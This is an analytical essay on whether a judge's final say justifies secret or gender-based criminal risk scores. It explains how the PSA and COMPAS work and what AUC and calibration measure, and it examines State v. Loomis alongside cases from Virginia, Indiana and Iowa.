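# Does a judge's final say justify secret or gender-based risk scores in court?

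## How risk scores reach a judge, and why the judge's final say is thought to justify them

A risk score is a number or category that estimates a person's chance of rearrest, reconviction or absence from court, based on how similar people behaved in the past. Courts in the United States, and some in other countries, use risk scores when deciding on bail and sentences, and parole boards use them when deciding whom to release from prison. The questionnaire, formula and cut-offs that produce a score make up a risk assessment tool. Some companies keep their tools' formulas secret, and some tools treat men and women differently. People who defend the scores against objections to either practice usually answer that a human judge makes the final decision and may disregard the score. Whether this final-say argument works depends a good deal on what the judge receives.

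### The decisions at stake

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant, who has not yet been convicted, will wait for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. According to *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023), a research summary from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an American project that helps courts adopt such tools, the judge may legally consider only whether the person will return to court and whether the person will avoid a new arrest. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that more than 10 million people are jailed after arrest each year and that the initial decision usually takes a few minutes. Roughly two thirds of the jurisdictions in a 2019 American survey used a pretrial assessment tool.

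Using risk scores at sentencing, after conviction, is messier because a sentence has several purposes, such as proportionate punishment and deterrence, and a forecast of reoffending bears on only some of them. Sentencing courts adopted the tools from probation and parole departments, which used them to plan supervision and treatment. The final-say argument also extends to parole, where a board rather than a judge decides whether a prisoner may leave before the sentence ends.

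### From a person's record to a score

Developers of a tool search a large set of past cases for recorded facts associated with later arrests or missed hearings. A statistical model gives each fact a weight. For each new person, staff look up or ask for the same facts, the software adds up the weighted values, and a conversion table turns the total into the number or category on the report. Most of this is old technology. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, could identify only one working tool in criminal justice built on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They also consider the data weak because nobody has a record of unreported crimes, so developers usually count rearrests or new convictions instead.

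The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is one of the two best-known tools, and its owners publish all of it. It uses nine factors: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest, prior misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, recent and older failures to appear in court, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The person's sex is not a factor. The software uses these factors to calculate separate scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent arrest.

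Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each factor, so anyone can score a case by hand. For example, a 21-year-old man arrested for a nonviolent offense might have another charge pending, one prior misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. For new arrest, his age adds 2 points, the pending charge 3, the conviction 1 and the missed date 1. The total of 7 converts to a score of 5 out of 6. For failure to appear he gets 4 points, which convert to a score of 4, and for violent arrest he gets 2, too few for the flag. If he were 23, his total for new arrest would be 5 and his score 4. His lawyer can work that out in a minute, and can also notice if a clerk has entered someone else's conviction. Under the project's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts must print the person's result on every factor next to the three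 scores.

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial product of Northpointe, now called equivant. It draws on the criminal file and an interview with the defendant. The risk part of its report is a chart with three bars, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A separate part covers needs such as housing, work and treatment for drug use.

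Northpointe discloses the form of its formula but not the weights. For the violent scale, its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of noncompliance. Software multiplies each input by a weight and combines the results, so that being older now or at first arrest lowers the score. The guide prints the letter *w* in place of each weight, but a hypothetical case gives some sense of their size. A man of 51, first arrested at 33, has five earlier arrests for assault, domestic violence and similar offenses, which put him in the top tenth for history of violence. His violent-risk score is 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, it would be 8. The violent scale leaves out the current offense because Northpointe found that it did not help the prediction.

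To turn a raw total into the score on the bar chart, Northpointe ranks it against a norming group, a reference population of people who went through the same assessment, and reports the tenth into which it falls. In a composite norming group of 7,381 people, a raw violent-risk total between −1.2 and −1.0 falls in the eighth tenth. Against a more violent group, the same total would rank lower. The agency that buys the software can choose among norming groups drawn from prisons, jails and probation, and by default the software ranks women against women and men against men. An 8 is therefore a rank, not an 80 percent chance of a new crime, though a judge in a hurry could read it that way. Because Northpointe labels scores of 8 to 10 "high", about three in ten members of the norming group count as high risk regardless of how many go on to offend.

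### What accuracy means

Researchers usually measure a tool's accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Suppose a court released seven people. The two who were later arrested had scores of 9 and 4, and the five who were not had scores of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. There are ten ways to pair an arrested person with an unarrested one. The 9 is higher than all five of the unarrested people's scores, and the 4 is higher than two of them, so the arrested person had the higher score in seven of the ten pairs and the AUC is 0.70. Random guessing would get about 0.5, and a perfect tool would get 1.0.

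Real tools do about as well as this toy one. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUC values in that review ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUC values from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 participants. Small studies and studies involving the tool's developers tended to report better results.

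Sources describe similar accuracy values differently. The pretrial reviewers call their findings typically good to excellent, Northpointe calls values of 0.65 to 0.74 for COMPAS generally moderate to strong, and Fazel's team calls a similar range poor to moderate. The pairs are more informative than these labels. At 0.70, the tool ranks the wrong person higher in three pairs out of ten. That may still be more accurate than an unaided judge. A 1996 analysis of 136 studies, in education and psychology as well as criminal justice, found that statistical prediction was on average more accurate than professional judgment, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the direct comparisons with judges mixed.

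AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the seven scores above were all twice as high, the AUC would still be 0.70. Judging the size of the risk requires calibration, which means that people given the same score reoffend at the same rate, overall or in each group. If a tool reports probabilities, good calibration also means that about 10 percent of people with a predicted risk of 10 percent reoffend. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, checked the calibration of a version of COMPAS for probation and found that actual rearrest rates were close to expected rates across the ten scores. The rearrest rate was 16.9 percent for people the tool placed at low risk, 32.7 percent for those at medium risk and 53.8 percent for those at high risk.

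That is a respectable result, and few tools have one like it. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel's team gathered reported calibration. Both concerned Static-99, a tool for assessing sex offenders, and in one the tool predicted almost twice as many reoffenders as there were. A tool that is well calibrated where its developers built it can also be badly calibrated a few counties away, where police make arrests at a different rate. The standard advice is therefore that a court should test a tool on local cases before using it.

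The New York figures also show why a score describes a group. A little over half of the people in the high-risk category were rearrested, and a judge cannot tell from the score whether a particular defendant will be. Northpointe tells users that its scales identify groups of high-risk offenders, "not a particular high-risk individual". ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation of COMPAS in Florida, described Brisha Borden, who got an 8 after she and a friend took a child's bike and scooter, and who did not reoffend. Her case is not evidence that the tool was badly calibrated, because a calibrated tool also gives high scores to many people who do not reoffend. It does show that a judge who treats the score as a fact about the person may be wrong about that person.

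### The final-say argument

Both tools come with an assurance that the judge stays in charge. A public leaflet, the Arnold Foundation's *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, promises that "the final decision will always be made by a judge". Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, who favor pretrial tools, write that the tools should neither settle a release decision alone nor replace the judge. As advice on good practice this is hard to quarrel with. The final-say argument asks more of it, since it uses the judge's role to excuse defects in the score. Spelled out, it runs like this:

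1. The score is only information.
2. The judge knows the score's limits.
3. The judge can disregard the score.
4. The judge gives reasons that hold up without the score.
5. So the score's defects do not pass into the decision.

The first four are claims about how a particular court works, so each could be true in some courts but not others.

A score does more than inform a judge once a rule attaches a consequence to it, such as a bail condition for everyone who scores 5 or above. Labels raise a milder version of the problem, because a judge who reads "high risk" gets both a forecast and someone else's opinion about how much risk is too much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that where to draw the line between medium and high is a question of values, since a lower line means more false alarms and a higher one means more missed offenders.

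To understand a score's limits, the judge would have to know which norming group the defendant was ranked against, whether anyone has tested the tool locally, and how often people with this score were in fact rearrested. Opacity, the inability of the defendant, the judge or both to learn how a score was produced, can keep the judge from finding out some of this. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the leading case on COMPAS at sentencing, a defense expert had testified that the sentencing court did not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Disclosure alone would not ensure that the judge understands the score, because a judge with every document could still misread an 8 as an 80 percent chance of rearrest.

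The judge's final say cannot justify the score if a statute makes the score binding. Even a judge who is legally free to disregard it may seldom be able to do so, because of lack of time, fear of the headline if a "high-risk" defendant commits a murder, or automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough independent checking. The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that warnings would change much. He said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, all else being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely. Counting overrides, human decisions that depart from what the tool recommends, can provide some evidence of whether judges use their discretion. Northpointe expected corrections staff to disagree with a computed risk in about 10 percent of cases and told them to record why. Almost no overrides in a court would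 be reason to suspect that its judges defer to the tool. Frequent overrides would show that judges do depart from it, but not whether they do so in the right cases.

Reasons independent of the score are harder to find than they seem, because the tools use the same facts that judges already use. A judge who cites the PSA score and then lists the defendant's missed court dates as a separate reason has counted those dates twice. An independent reason would come from outside the formula, such as a new job or, for the COMPAS violent scale, the current offense. If the judge records no reasons, nobody can tell whether they were independent of the score.

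Even if all four claims hold, the conclusion also depends on assuming that a defect in a score matters only when it changes the outcome. This is plausible for an arithmetical error. It is much less plausible when the complaint is that the state relied on evidence the defendant had no chance to contest, or classified the defendant by a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex or race on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Those can be wrongs even if the sentence would have been the same.

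The argument from the judge's final say is also in tension with the reason courts adopt risk scores. Courts hope the scores will lead to better decisions, and a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them. When a score changes a decision, an error in the score can affect the outcome as easily as an insight can. Defenders can reply that a judge who knows the tool well will use the insights and catch most of the errors. That position is coherent, but it depends on judges being able to tell the two apart, and having the final say does not show that they can.

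### Five degrees of automation

The phrase "the judge decides" can describe at least five arrangements, which differ greatly in how much they leave for the judge to do.

| Degree | What the score does | What is left to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Appears in the file with no proposal attached | Deciding what weight it deserves, if any |
| 2. Recommendation | Leads to a proposed outcome | Accepting or rejecting the proposal freely |
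| 3. Default recommendation | Fixes an outcome by rule unless the judge acts | Taking a step or giving a reason to avoid that outcome |
| 4. Eligibility bar | Alone settles whether a human may consider the person at all | Deciding the cases that get past the bar |
| 5. Decision without a human | Settles the outcome | Nothing |

If a presentence report includes a COMPAS chart but proposes no sentence, the chart only gives the judge information. The PSA normally leads to a recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* tells local courts to draw up a Release Conditions Matrix before they start using the PSA. The matrix is a policy that matches combinations of scores to conditions of release, so a judge who receives the matching conditions with the scores is receiving a recommendation. Staff may already have overridden the score before the judge opens the file,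 since professional standards for pretrial agencies call for a policy on when staff may recommend something other than what the score indicates.

How much a risk score constrains a judge depends on the rules around the tool, not on its formula. A county could turn its matrix into a default recommendation by requiring written reasons for any departure, without changing how the PSA assigns points. Once the score sets a default, it is no longer only information, though the judge can still reach a different result. If a score makes some people ineligible for consideration, the judge may have real discretion over the others, but that discretion doesn't help those who are excluded. If no human takes part in the decision, there is no final say that could justify the score.

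## How State v. Loomis rested the use of a risk score on the judge's discretion

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis in Wisconsin in 2013 was about as free as a judge given a risk score can be. He received a COMPAS chart as information, no rule tied the sentence to it, and he could ignore it. If the judge's final say does not justify using a score in that case, it is unlikely to do so where a score carries more force. Wisconsin's highest court accepted a version of the final-say argument in 2016, with conditions, and courts in other states have accepted simpler versions.

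### The sentence

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse and charged him with five crimes. Loomis said he drove the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets a judge count them toward a higher sentence on the remaining charges.

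Corrections staff then prepared a presentence report, a file on the offender's background, and attached a COMPAS assessment. Loomis scored high on all three scales. Staff included a warning that risk scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor still cited the high scores as factors in determining the sentence.

Judge Scott Horne talked mostly about factors other than the COMPAS risk score, according to the hearing transcript in the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017). He discussed Loomis's chaotic childhood, his earlier convictions, the two revocations of his supervision, his apparent refusal to take responsibility and the danger to bystanders. Near the end he told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He said he was ruling out probation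 because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history, his history on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending.

Horne imposed consecutive terms of two years of confinement for fleeing and four for the car charge, followed by five years of supervision. The total was eleven years, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half. The six years of confinement were in addition to two and a half in a separate drug case.

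Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, the forensic psychologist David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about incarceration and that a court using it at sentencing ran a "tremendous risk" of overestimating how dangerous a person was. Judge Horne denied the request. He said he had used the score only to corroborate what he had already concluded, and that without it "the sentence would have been exactly the same".

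### What the court allowed and what it forbade

Wisconsin's court of appeals asked the state's supreme court whether using a COMPAS risk score at sentencing violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The supreme court held, without dissent, that it does not if the judge uses the score properly. Loomis had objected that the formula was secret, that the score took account of his gender, and that a statistic about a group cannot support a sentence for an individual. The court rejected all three objections, and it relied most on the judge's discretion in rejecting the third.

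The court conceded a good deal to Loomis on whether a risk score allows an individualized sentence. The justices quoted the corrections department's explanation that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even without ever having committed a violent offense. If such a score were the determinative factor, they said, there would be a real question whether the defendant had received an individualized sentence. But the score did not have to be determinative. The corrections department expected its staff to override the computed risk in some cases, and the justices expected judges to use the same discretion. They reasoned that a judge who weighs the score along with everything else has more information and can fit the sentence more closely to the person.

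This answer depends on something keeping the score in its place, so the court set rules. A judge may use a COMPAS risk score as one relevant factor in:

- diverting low-risk people who would otherwise go to prison to some alternative,
- assessing whether officials can supervise a person safely and effectively in the community, and
- setting the conditions of probation and supervision, and the response when someone violates them.

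A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can be supervised safely and effectively in the community. The court reasoned that a sentence has purposes, such as retribution and deterrence, that COMPAS does not address, and it called the tool "a poor fit" for deciding the length of a sentence.

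The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must include a written notice of the limits on the score's use and five cautions: that Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors; that the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals; that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk; that the tool compares defendants with a national sample and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin; and that Northpointe developed it for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing. The court wanted officials to update the notice as research came in.

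These cautions give a judge reasons to doubt the score but no guidance on how to act on them. *State v. Loomis*, a comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the notice leaves out how strong the criticisms are and that judges lack the information to assess this themselves. A judge who sees an 8 and then reads that no one has validated the tool locally can't tell whether to treat the 8 as a 6 or a 3, or whether the true risk is even higher than the score suggests. The comment also warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to evidence one has already seen, however weak.

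The duty to give independent reasons constrains judges more, because a higher court can check whether the judge stated any. It is still easy to satisfy, because a defendant with a high score will usually also have a record that the judge can truthfully cite, even when the score was the deciding factor.

### Prison and the alternatives to it

The rules are hard to apply together. The court let the score count toward deciding whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community, but forbade using it to determine whether he went to prison. At the hearing, Horne said that a judge must impose probation unless the judge finds it inappropriate and explains why, so for someone in Loomis's position the two questions were much the same.

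The rules are consistent if "determine" means "settle". A judge may then let the score influence the choice between prison and probation, as long as it does not settle the choice. The court seems to have read its rule this way, since it concluded that COMPAS had not been determinative in deciding whether to incarcerate Loomis or for how long. But this reading makes the ban much weaker than it looks. If the rule instead means that the score must play no part in the decision to imprison, Judge Horne broke it in open court when he listed the risk assessment tools among his reasons for ruling out probation.

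Diversion also raises this problem. Suppose a judge is about to send two people with similar records to prison for the same kind of theft. One has a COMPAS score of 2 and the other an 8, so the judge diverts the first to a treatment program. This is a permitted use of the score, but it means the score determined which of the two goes to prison.

One respectable defense of this is that the person with the 8 gets the sentence the crime deserved, while the person with the 2 gets a break. The court quoted scholars who held that a forecast should not lead to more time than an offender morally deserves, and a score that can only reduce a sentence respects that limit. But the defense works only if the judge decides on the deserved sentence before looking at the score, which the court's rules do not require. In Loomis's case, the score counted against the more lenient option.

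A defective risk score can do serious harm even when judges use it only for leniency. If a person who scored 8 should have scored 2, that person missed diversion from prison because of the error. The time in prison is just as long whether the judge treated it as the starting point or added it because of the score.

### Considering a score and relying on it

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but thought the majority had been careless with the words "rely" and "consider." The court of appeals had asked whether judges may *rely* on COMPAS, and the majority answered that they may *consider* it, at times using the words interchangeably. Roggensack cited dictionary definitions to show that considering a score means observing it and weighing it with other factors, while relying on it means depending on it. In her view, due process permits judges to consider COMPAS but forbids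 them to rely on it for the sentence.

The distinction is clear when everything else about a case supports prison, because a judge can then consider a high score without depending on it. It is harder to apply in close cases. If a judge finds the arguments for prison and probation almost evenly balanced, sees a high score and chooses prison, the judge has weighed the score with other factors, as Roggensack allows. But the sentence also depends on the score, which she says it must not.

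The majority's term, "determinative factor", has the same ambiguity. It could mean a factor that would have settled the outcome by itself, or one without which the outcome would have been different. If the rule prohibits only the first kind, judges may let a score tip a close case, and a defect in the score can then put someone in prison. If it also prohibits the second, judges may read the score but must never let it change their decision. The court did not say which it meant, and did not need to in Loomis's case because it accepted that the score had made no difference.

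Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but would also have required every judge who considers a risk score to evaluate, on the record, the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular sentence. That record would give an appeals court some evidence that the judge understood the score, while the notice the majority required is evidence only that the judge received some warnings.

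Abrahamson was troubled by how little her own court understood COMPAS. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked both sides how it works and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief about the tool, and the court had refused without comment. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The court's difficulty is also awkward for her proposal, under which a busy trial judge would have to evaluate a tool that the state's highest court had struggled to understand. She acknowledged the burden but regarded explaining a sentence as a basic part of the job. One could go further and say that a judge who cannot give such an explanation should not use the score.

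### Would the sentence have been the same?

Horne's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence anyway supported much of the ruling. When he sentenced Loomis in 2013, he had the corrections department's warning but not the five cautions, which did not yet exist. The Wisconsin Supreme Court excused their absence because the cautions were meant partly to stop judges from giving a score undue weight, and it found that Horne had given this one "little or no weight". Loomis's gender claim failed partly for a similar reason. He had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had actually relied on gender, which a defendant can hardly do when the best evidence of what moved the judge is the judge's own account.

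There are good reasons to believe Horne on the choice between prison and probation. Loomis had a long record and had repeatedly failed on supervision. According to Horne's summary at the hearing, even Loomis's lawyer asked for a year and a half of confinement. The lawyer who argued the appeal conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had not referred to COMPAS.

It is less certain whether the risk score affected the length of the sentence. The corrections department had recommended a year and a half of confinement on one count and two to three years on the other, not including any increase for repeat offending. Horne imposed two years and four years. He said the sentences reflected the gravity of the crime and "the risk that you pose to the public", and he also considered the ten years that prosecutors were recommending for the other man in the car. He could have judged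 the risk from Loomis's history alone, but he also had a chart that rated Loomis as high risk on every scale.

A judge probably could not know whether he would have given the same sentence without the risk score. Horne had already seen the score when he had to answer that question, at a hearing about whether his own sentence should stand. He may have been sincere and still been wrong about how much the score influenced him. An appeals court would have much better evidence if the judge had written down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS report, but Wisconsin's rules do not require this.

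Horne compared the sentence he gave with the one he would have given with no score. That comparison suits Loomis's argument that courts should never use COMPAS at sentencing, but not an argument that a score was inaccurate. Suppose a judge would give six years with no score, six with a high score and four with a low one. If a flaw in the tool turns a low score into a high one, it adds two years to the sentence, yet the judge can still truthfully say that the sentence would have been the same without the tool. Horne did not say what sentence he would have given if Loomis had scored low.

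If Horne was right that the score changed nothing, it is hard to see why the state should supply it.

A risk score can be worth having across hundreds of cases even if it makes no difference in most of them. A second medical opinion that agrees with the first is similarly worth getting, because it might have disagreed. That is a good answer to the objection that a score is pointless if it only confirms the judge's view. But the benefit comes from the cases in which the score changes the judge's mind, and in those cases nobody can say that the sentence would have been the same anyway.

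Corroboration is also weaker when the sources overlap. The COMPAS report on Loomis listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, which recorded twelve arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and five or more returns to custody while on parole. Horne cited Loomis's history, his history on supervision and the risk tools together as signs of high risk, but the tools had drawn on the same history. The score added an estimate, based on other people's outcomes, of how much such a history matters. Without knowing how the tool weights its inputs, a judge cannot tell how much of the agreement is new evidence and how much is the same record counted again.

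### The federal government's brief

Loomis asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. The Wisconsin Department of Justice replied that a judge may consider a risk assessment but not base the sentence on it, and that Judge Horne had based Loomis's sentence entirely on other factors. According to the docket for *No. 16-6387* (2016), the Court invited the federal government's views in March 2017 and refused to hear the case on June 26. Such a refusal leaves the state ruling in place without endorsing it.

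Lawyers for the U.S. Department of Justice had advised the refusal in their *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed that May. They agreed with the Wisconsin court's result on secrecy, but on a narrow ground. The presentence report included an instruction not to use the scores to decide on prison or the length of the sentence, and the Wisconsin court had found that Horne followed it. The lawyers therefore argued that undisclosed information had formed no part of the basis for the sentence. That is hard to reconcile with what Horne said when he ruled out probation, which they quoted in the same brief.

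The brief said that an undisclosed formula might raise due process concerns if the defendant could not see the facts that went into it, or if the scores formed part of a sentencing "matrix" or established a "presumptive" term of imprisonment. Its defense of secret scores therefore covered scores used as information, but might not cover scores used as default recommendations. Horne had made a similar distinction, noting that risk assessments raise legitimate issues in settings such as bail, where they may carry substantial weight.

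The lawyers said that how far a score may reflect statistical differences between men and women was a serious constitutional question, but that this case was a poor one for answering it. They added that any constitutional error was probably harmless, because Horne would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Much of the argument for leaving the ruling alone therefore relied on Horne's own account of what he would have done.

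### Other states

Twelve years before the Wisconsin ruling, the Court of Appeals of Virginia upheld a sentence in which the risk score plainly played a larger part (*Christopher Drew Brooks v. Commonwealth of Virginia*, 2004). Brooks pleaded guilty to statutory rape, and Virginia's sentencing guidelines recommended 7 to 16 months in prison. His score on a risk assessment tool for sex offenders raised the top of that range to 24 months, and the judge sentenced him to 18.

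Brooks argued that the increase was fundamentally unfair and violated due process. The court replied that the guidelines do not bind the judge, that the law allowed 2 to 10 years for the crime, and that the trial judge had used his own judgment within those limits. It did not examine whether the tool was any good or whether Brooks would have received 18 months without it. He might have, but 18 months was above the original guideline range, and the score raised the range enough to include it, so the sentence no longer counted as unusually long.

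On this reasoning, the defendant had no complaint about how the state had arrived at its recommendation, because the judge had the final say and could have ignored it. Three weeks later, in *Brian David Luttrell v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (2004), the same court, the Court of Appeals of Virginia, affirmed the conviction of another man who had argued that the assessment instrument behind his sentence was unreliable. In a brief of its own, the ACLU of Virginia, a civil liberties group, accepted that judges did not have to use the risk score. But it objected that the system lengthened sentences on the basis of age, employment history and education, and that judges who used the score could give high scorers up to three times the normal sentence.

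The Indiana Supreme Court examined the purpose of a risk score more closely in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). The defendant, a 20-year-old, had admitted receiving stolen property and being a habitual offender. He had scored 41, in the high-risk range, on the LSI-R, a questionnaire that covers criminal history, work, family, companions, attitudes and other topics. A separate screening tool indicated a high probability of substance dependence. The trial judge mentioned both results twice and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

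The court approved of judges using risk scores and encouraged them to do so. It held that a score may shape how a defendant serves a sentence, including whether to suspend all or part of it, how to design probation and which treatment program to choose. But it also held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and is not meant to set the sentence's overall length. The distinction between length and manner is less sharp than it sounds, because a defendant serves the suspended part of a sentence in prison only after violating its conditions. A judge who suspends two years of a six-year sentence because of a score therefore reduces the time in prison without changing the official length.

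The court also gave the best answer to the complaint about double counting. Malenchik's scores partly reflected facts that other evidence had already shown, and the court saw nothing wrong with that because evidence at sentencing hearings often overlaps. This is a persuasive argument for letting judges see the score, but it does not help them decide how much extra weight to give a repeated fact. The court left that to the judge's "sound discernment".

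As in Wisconsin, the ruling depended on a finding that the judge had not relied on the scores in a forbidden way, but the transcript was unclear because the court reporter had left out some punctuation. The justices admitted that they could not tell whether the judge had called the risk of reoffending "quite high according to the LSIR" and the screening tool, or had called the risk quite high and then begun a new sentence about what the tools showed Malenchik needed. They still concluded that the judge had not treated either result as an independent aggravating factor, citing Malenchik's criminal history, probation violations and dishonesty.

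Indiana judges are equally free to disregard a score that favors the defendant. In a companion case summarized by the Indiana Office of Court Services (2010), the court found no error when a trial judge disregarded a defendant's LSI-R score, and repeated that a score cannot count as a mitigating factor. The ability to set a score aside protects the judge's authority, but it can protect the defendant only from an unfavorable score.

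The Iowa cases of 2018 show how easily the question can go unanswered. Montez Guise had pleaded guilty to burglary, and under the plea agreement the prosecution recommended a suspended sentence. His presentence report had one line about a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised, which said he should be under intensive supervision but gave no score, explanation or error rate. The judge referred to that line when rejecting the deal and sending him to prison for up to ten years, so a recommended level of supervision became part of the case for imprisonment.

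Iowa's court of appeals threw out Guise's sentence because it found no legislative authority for using the tool at sentencing. The Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018) reversed that decision. Guise had not argued that the tool lacked legislative authority, and he had not raised his due process objection at sentencing, so the justices declined to decide either issue. The American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) reported that they disposed of two other challenges the same way that day. Guise could still claim in a separate proceeding that his lawyer had been ineffective.

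Justice Brent Appel agreed that Guise had objected too late, but he warned in a separate opinion against presenting the results of risk tools without statistical context. Iowa courts require prosecutors who present a DNA match to include the probability of a random match, and he thought risk tools needed similar context. He did not want bare conclusions "mounted on spikes and paraded around our courtrooms". He recalled that the FBI had for years promoted a method of matching bullets without fully explaining to courts how little a match meant. He thought a reasonably competent defense lawyer in 2017 should have known about the possible attacks on risk tools. He also saw why a lawyer might stay quiet, since an objection would draw the judge's attention to a line the judge might otherwise overlook.

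Relying on the judge to catch a bad score has a practical weakness, because a judge usually depends on the defense to point out what is wrong with it. The defense may not know, or may have a good reason not to say.

By contrast, Ryan Allen, who was being resentenced in Iowa, raised a specific defect in his risk assessment. It counted his unemployment before prison against him, although he now had a prison job. In March 2025, the Iowa Court of Appeals affirmed his sentence, holding that the judge had properly exercised discretion in considering the assessment (Iowa Judicial Branch, 2025). A judge can discount a fact after hearing that it is out of date, but can't do the same with an undisclosed weight.

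## Secret formulas: what the defendant and the judge cannot check

The final-say argument depends on the judge knowing a score's limits. Opacity can keep the judge from knowing them, but the word covers several problems, and fixing one may not help with the others.

The best-known reason for keeping a risk formula secret is trade secrecy, which Northpointe cited for withholding the COMPAS weights. A contract can also keep a tool secret. San Francisco's Superior Court got the PSA free from the Arnold Foundation and began using it in 2016, under an agreement that barred the court from disclosing any information about the tool, according to TRAILS's *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark*. The Benton Institute's *When the Government Rules by Software, Citizens are Left in the Dark* reports that the foundation later said it no longer required confidentiality, but a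 court representative said the gag clause was still in the contract. The PSA is now the usual example of an open tool, and opening it required a change of policy but not a simpler formula.

A judge may also not know the norming group, the people against whom a defendant's raw total is ranked. Corrections staff wrote in Loomis's presentence report that COMPAS had been validated on "a national norming population", a phrase his lawyer quoted to the state supreme court (Michael Rosenberg, *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, 2015). A judge cannot learn from that phrase who was in the group or when they were assessed. Publishing the weights would not solve this, because a lawyer who knew every weight could work out the raw total but not where it ranks. One more sentence in the report, stating who was in the group and when they were assessed, might solve it.

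When nobody has validated a tool locally, even the company does not know how well its scores predict rearrest in that county, so disclosure cannot reveal it and a study is needed. Agencies may also lack basic records. The law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 public-records requests in 23 states about the PSA and five other government tools. Some of the replies, taken at face value, meant that the agencies had never documented how they chose or used the tools.

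Finally, a model can be so complex that its own developers struggle to explain a particular result. Most risk scores in court do not have this problem, because a judge could follow their formulas on a single page. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most tools used by American state governments come from private companies and that many are proprietary. When a simple formula is secret, the seller has chosen to keep it secret, and the government accepted that choice when it bought the tool.

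### Gardner and the ruling in Loomis

Wisconsin defendants have a due process right to be sentenced on accurate information, which includes a right to review and verify the presentence report. Loomis argued that he could not verify a score without knowing how Northpointe had calculated it. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed the death penalty partly because of information in a presentence report that neither side's lawyers had seen. The lead opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that this violated due process because the sentence rested "at least in part" on information that Gardner had no opportunity to deny or explain.

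On that wording, the hidden information does not have to be the determinative factor. It is enough that the judge used it.

Wisconsin's court of appeals extended *Gardner* to lesser sentences in 1989, in *State v. Skaff*. It reasoned that because judges have so much discretion at sentencing, a significant inaccuracy in the report would probably affect the sentence. This is close to the reverse of the final-say argument, since a judge who can weigh anything in the file can also give weight to a mistake in it.

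The Wisconsin Supreme Court called Loomis's comparison with these cases "imperfect". He had the same copy of the COMPAS report as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, and he could argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. The justices concluded that this gave him a chance to respond, which Gardner had lacked.

The copy shared by Loomis and his judge does distinguish the two cases. Gardner's judge had read something the defense had not, whereas neither Loomis nor his judge knew the weights. It is fairer for neither to know than for only the judge to know, but Loomis was claiming a right to accurate information, and the score was not made accurate by the judge also not knowing the weights.

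Checking the 21 answers could reveal a mistake in Loomis's record, but not in the formula. They may not have covered all the inputs, either. The court described them as concerning criminal history, and noted that COMPAS also makes limited use of things that can change, such as criminal associates and substance abuse. The justices did not say whether Loomis could check how staff had recorded those.

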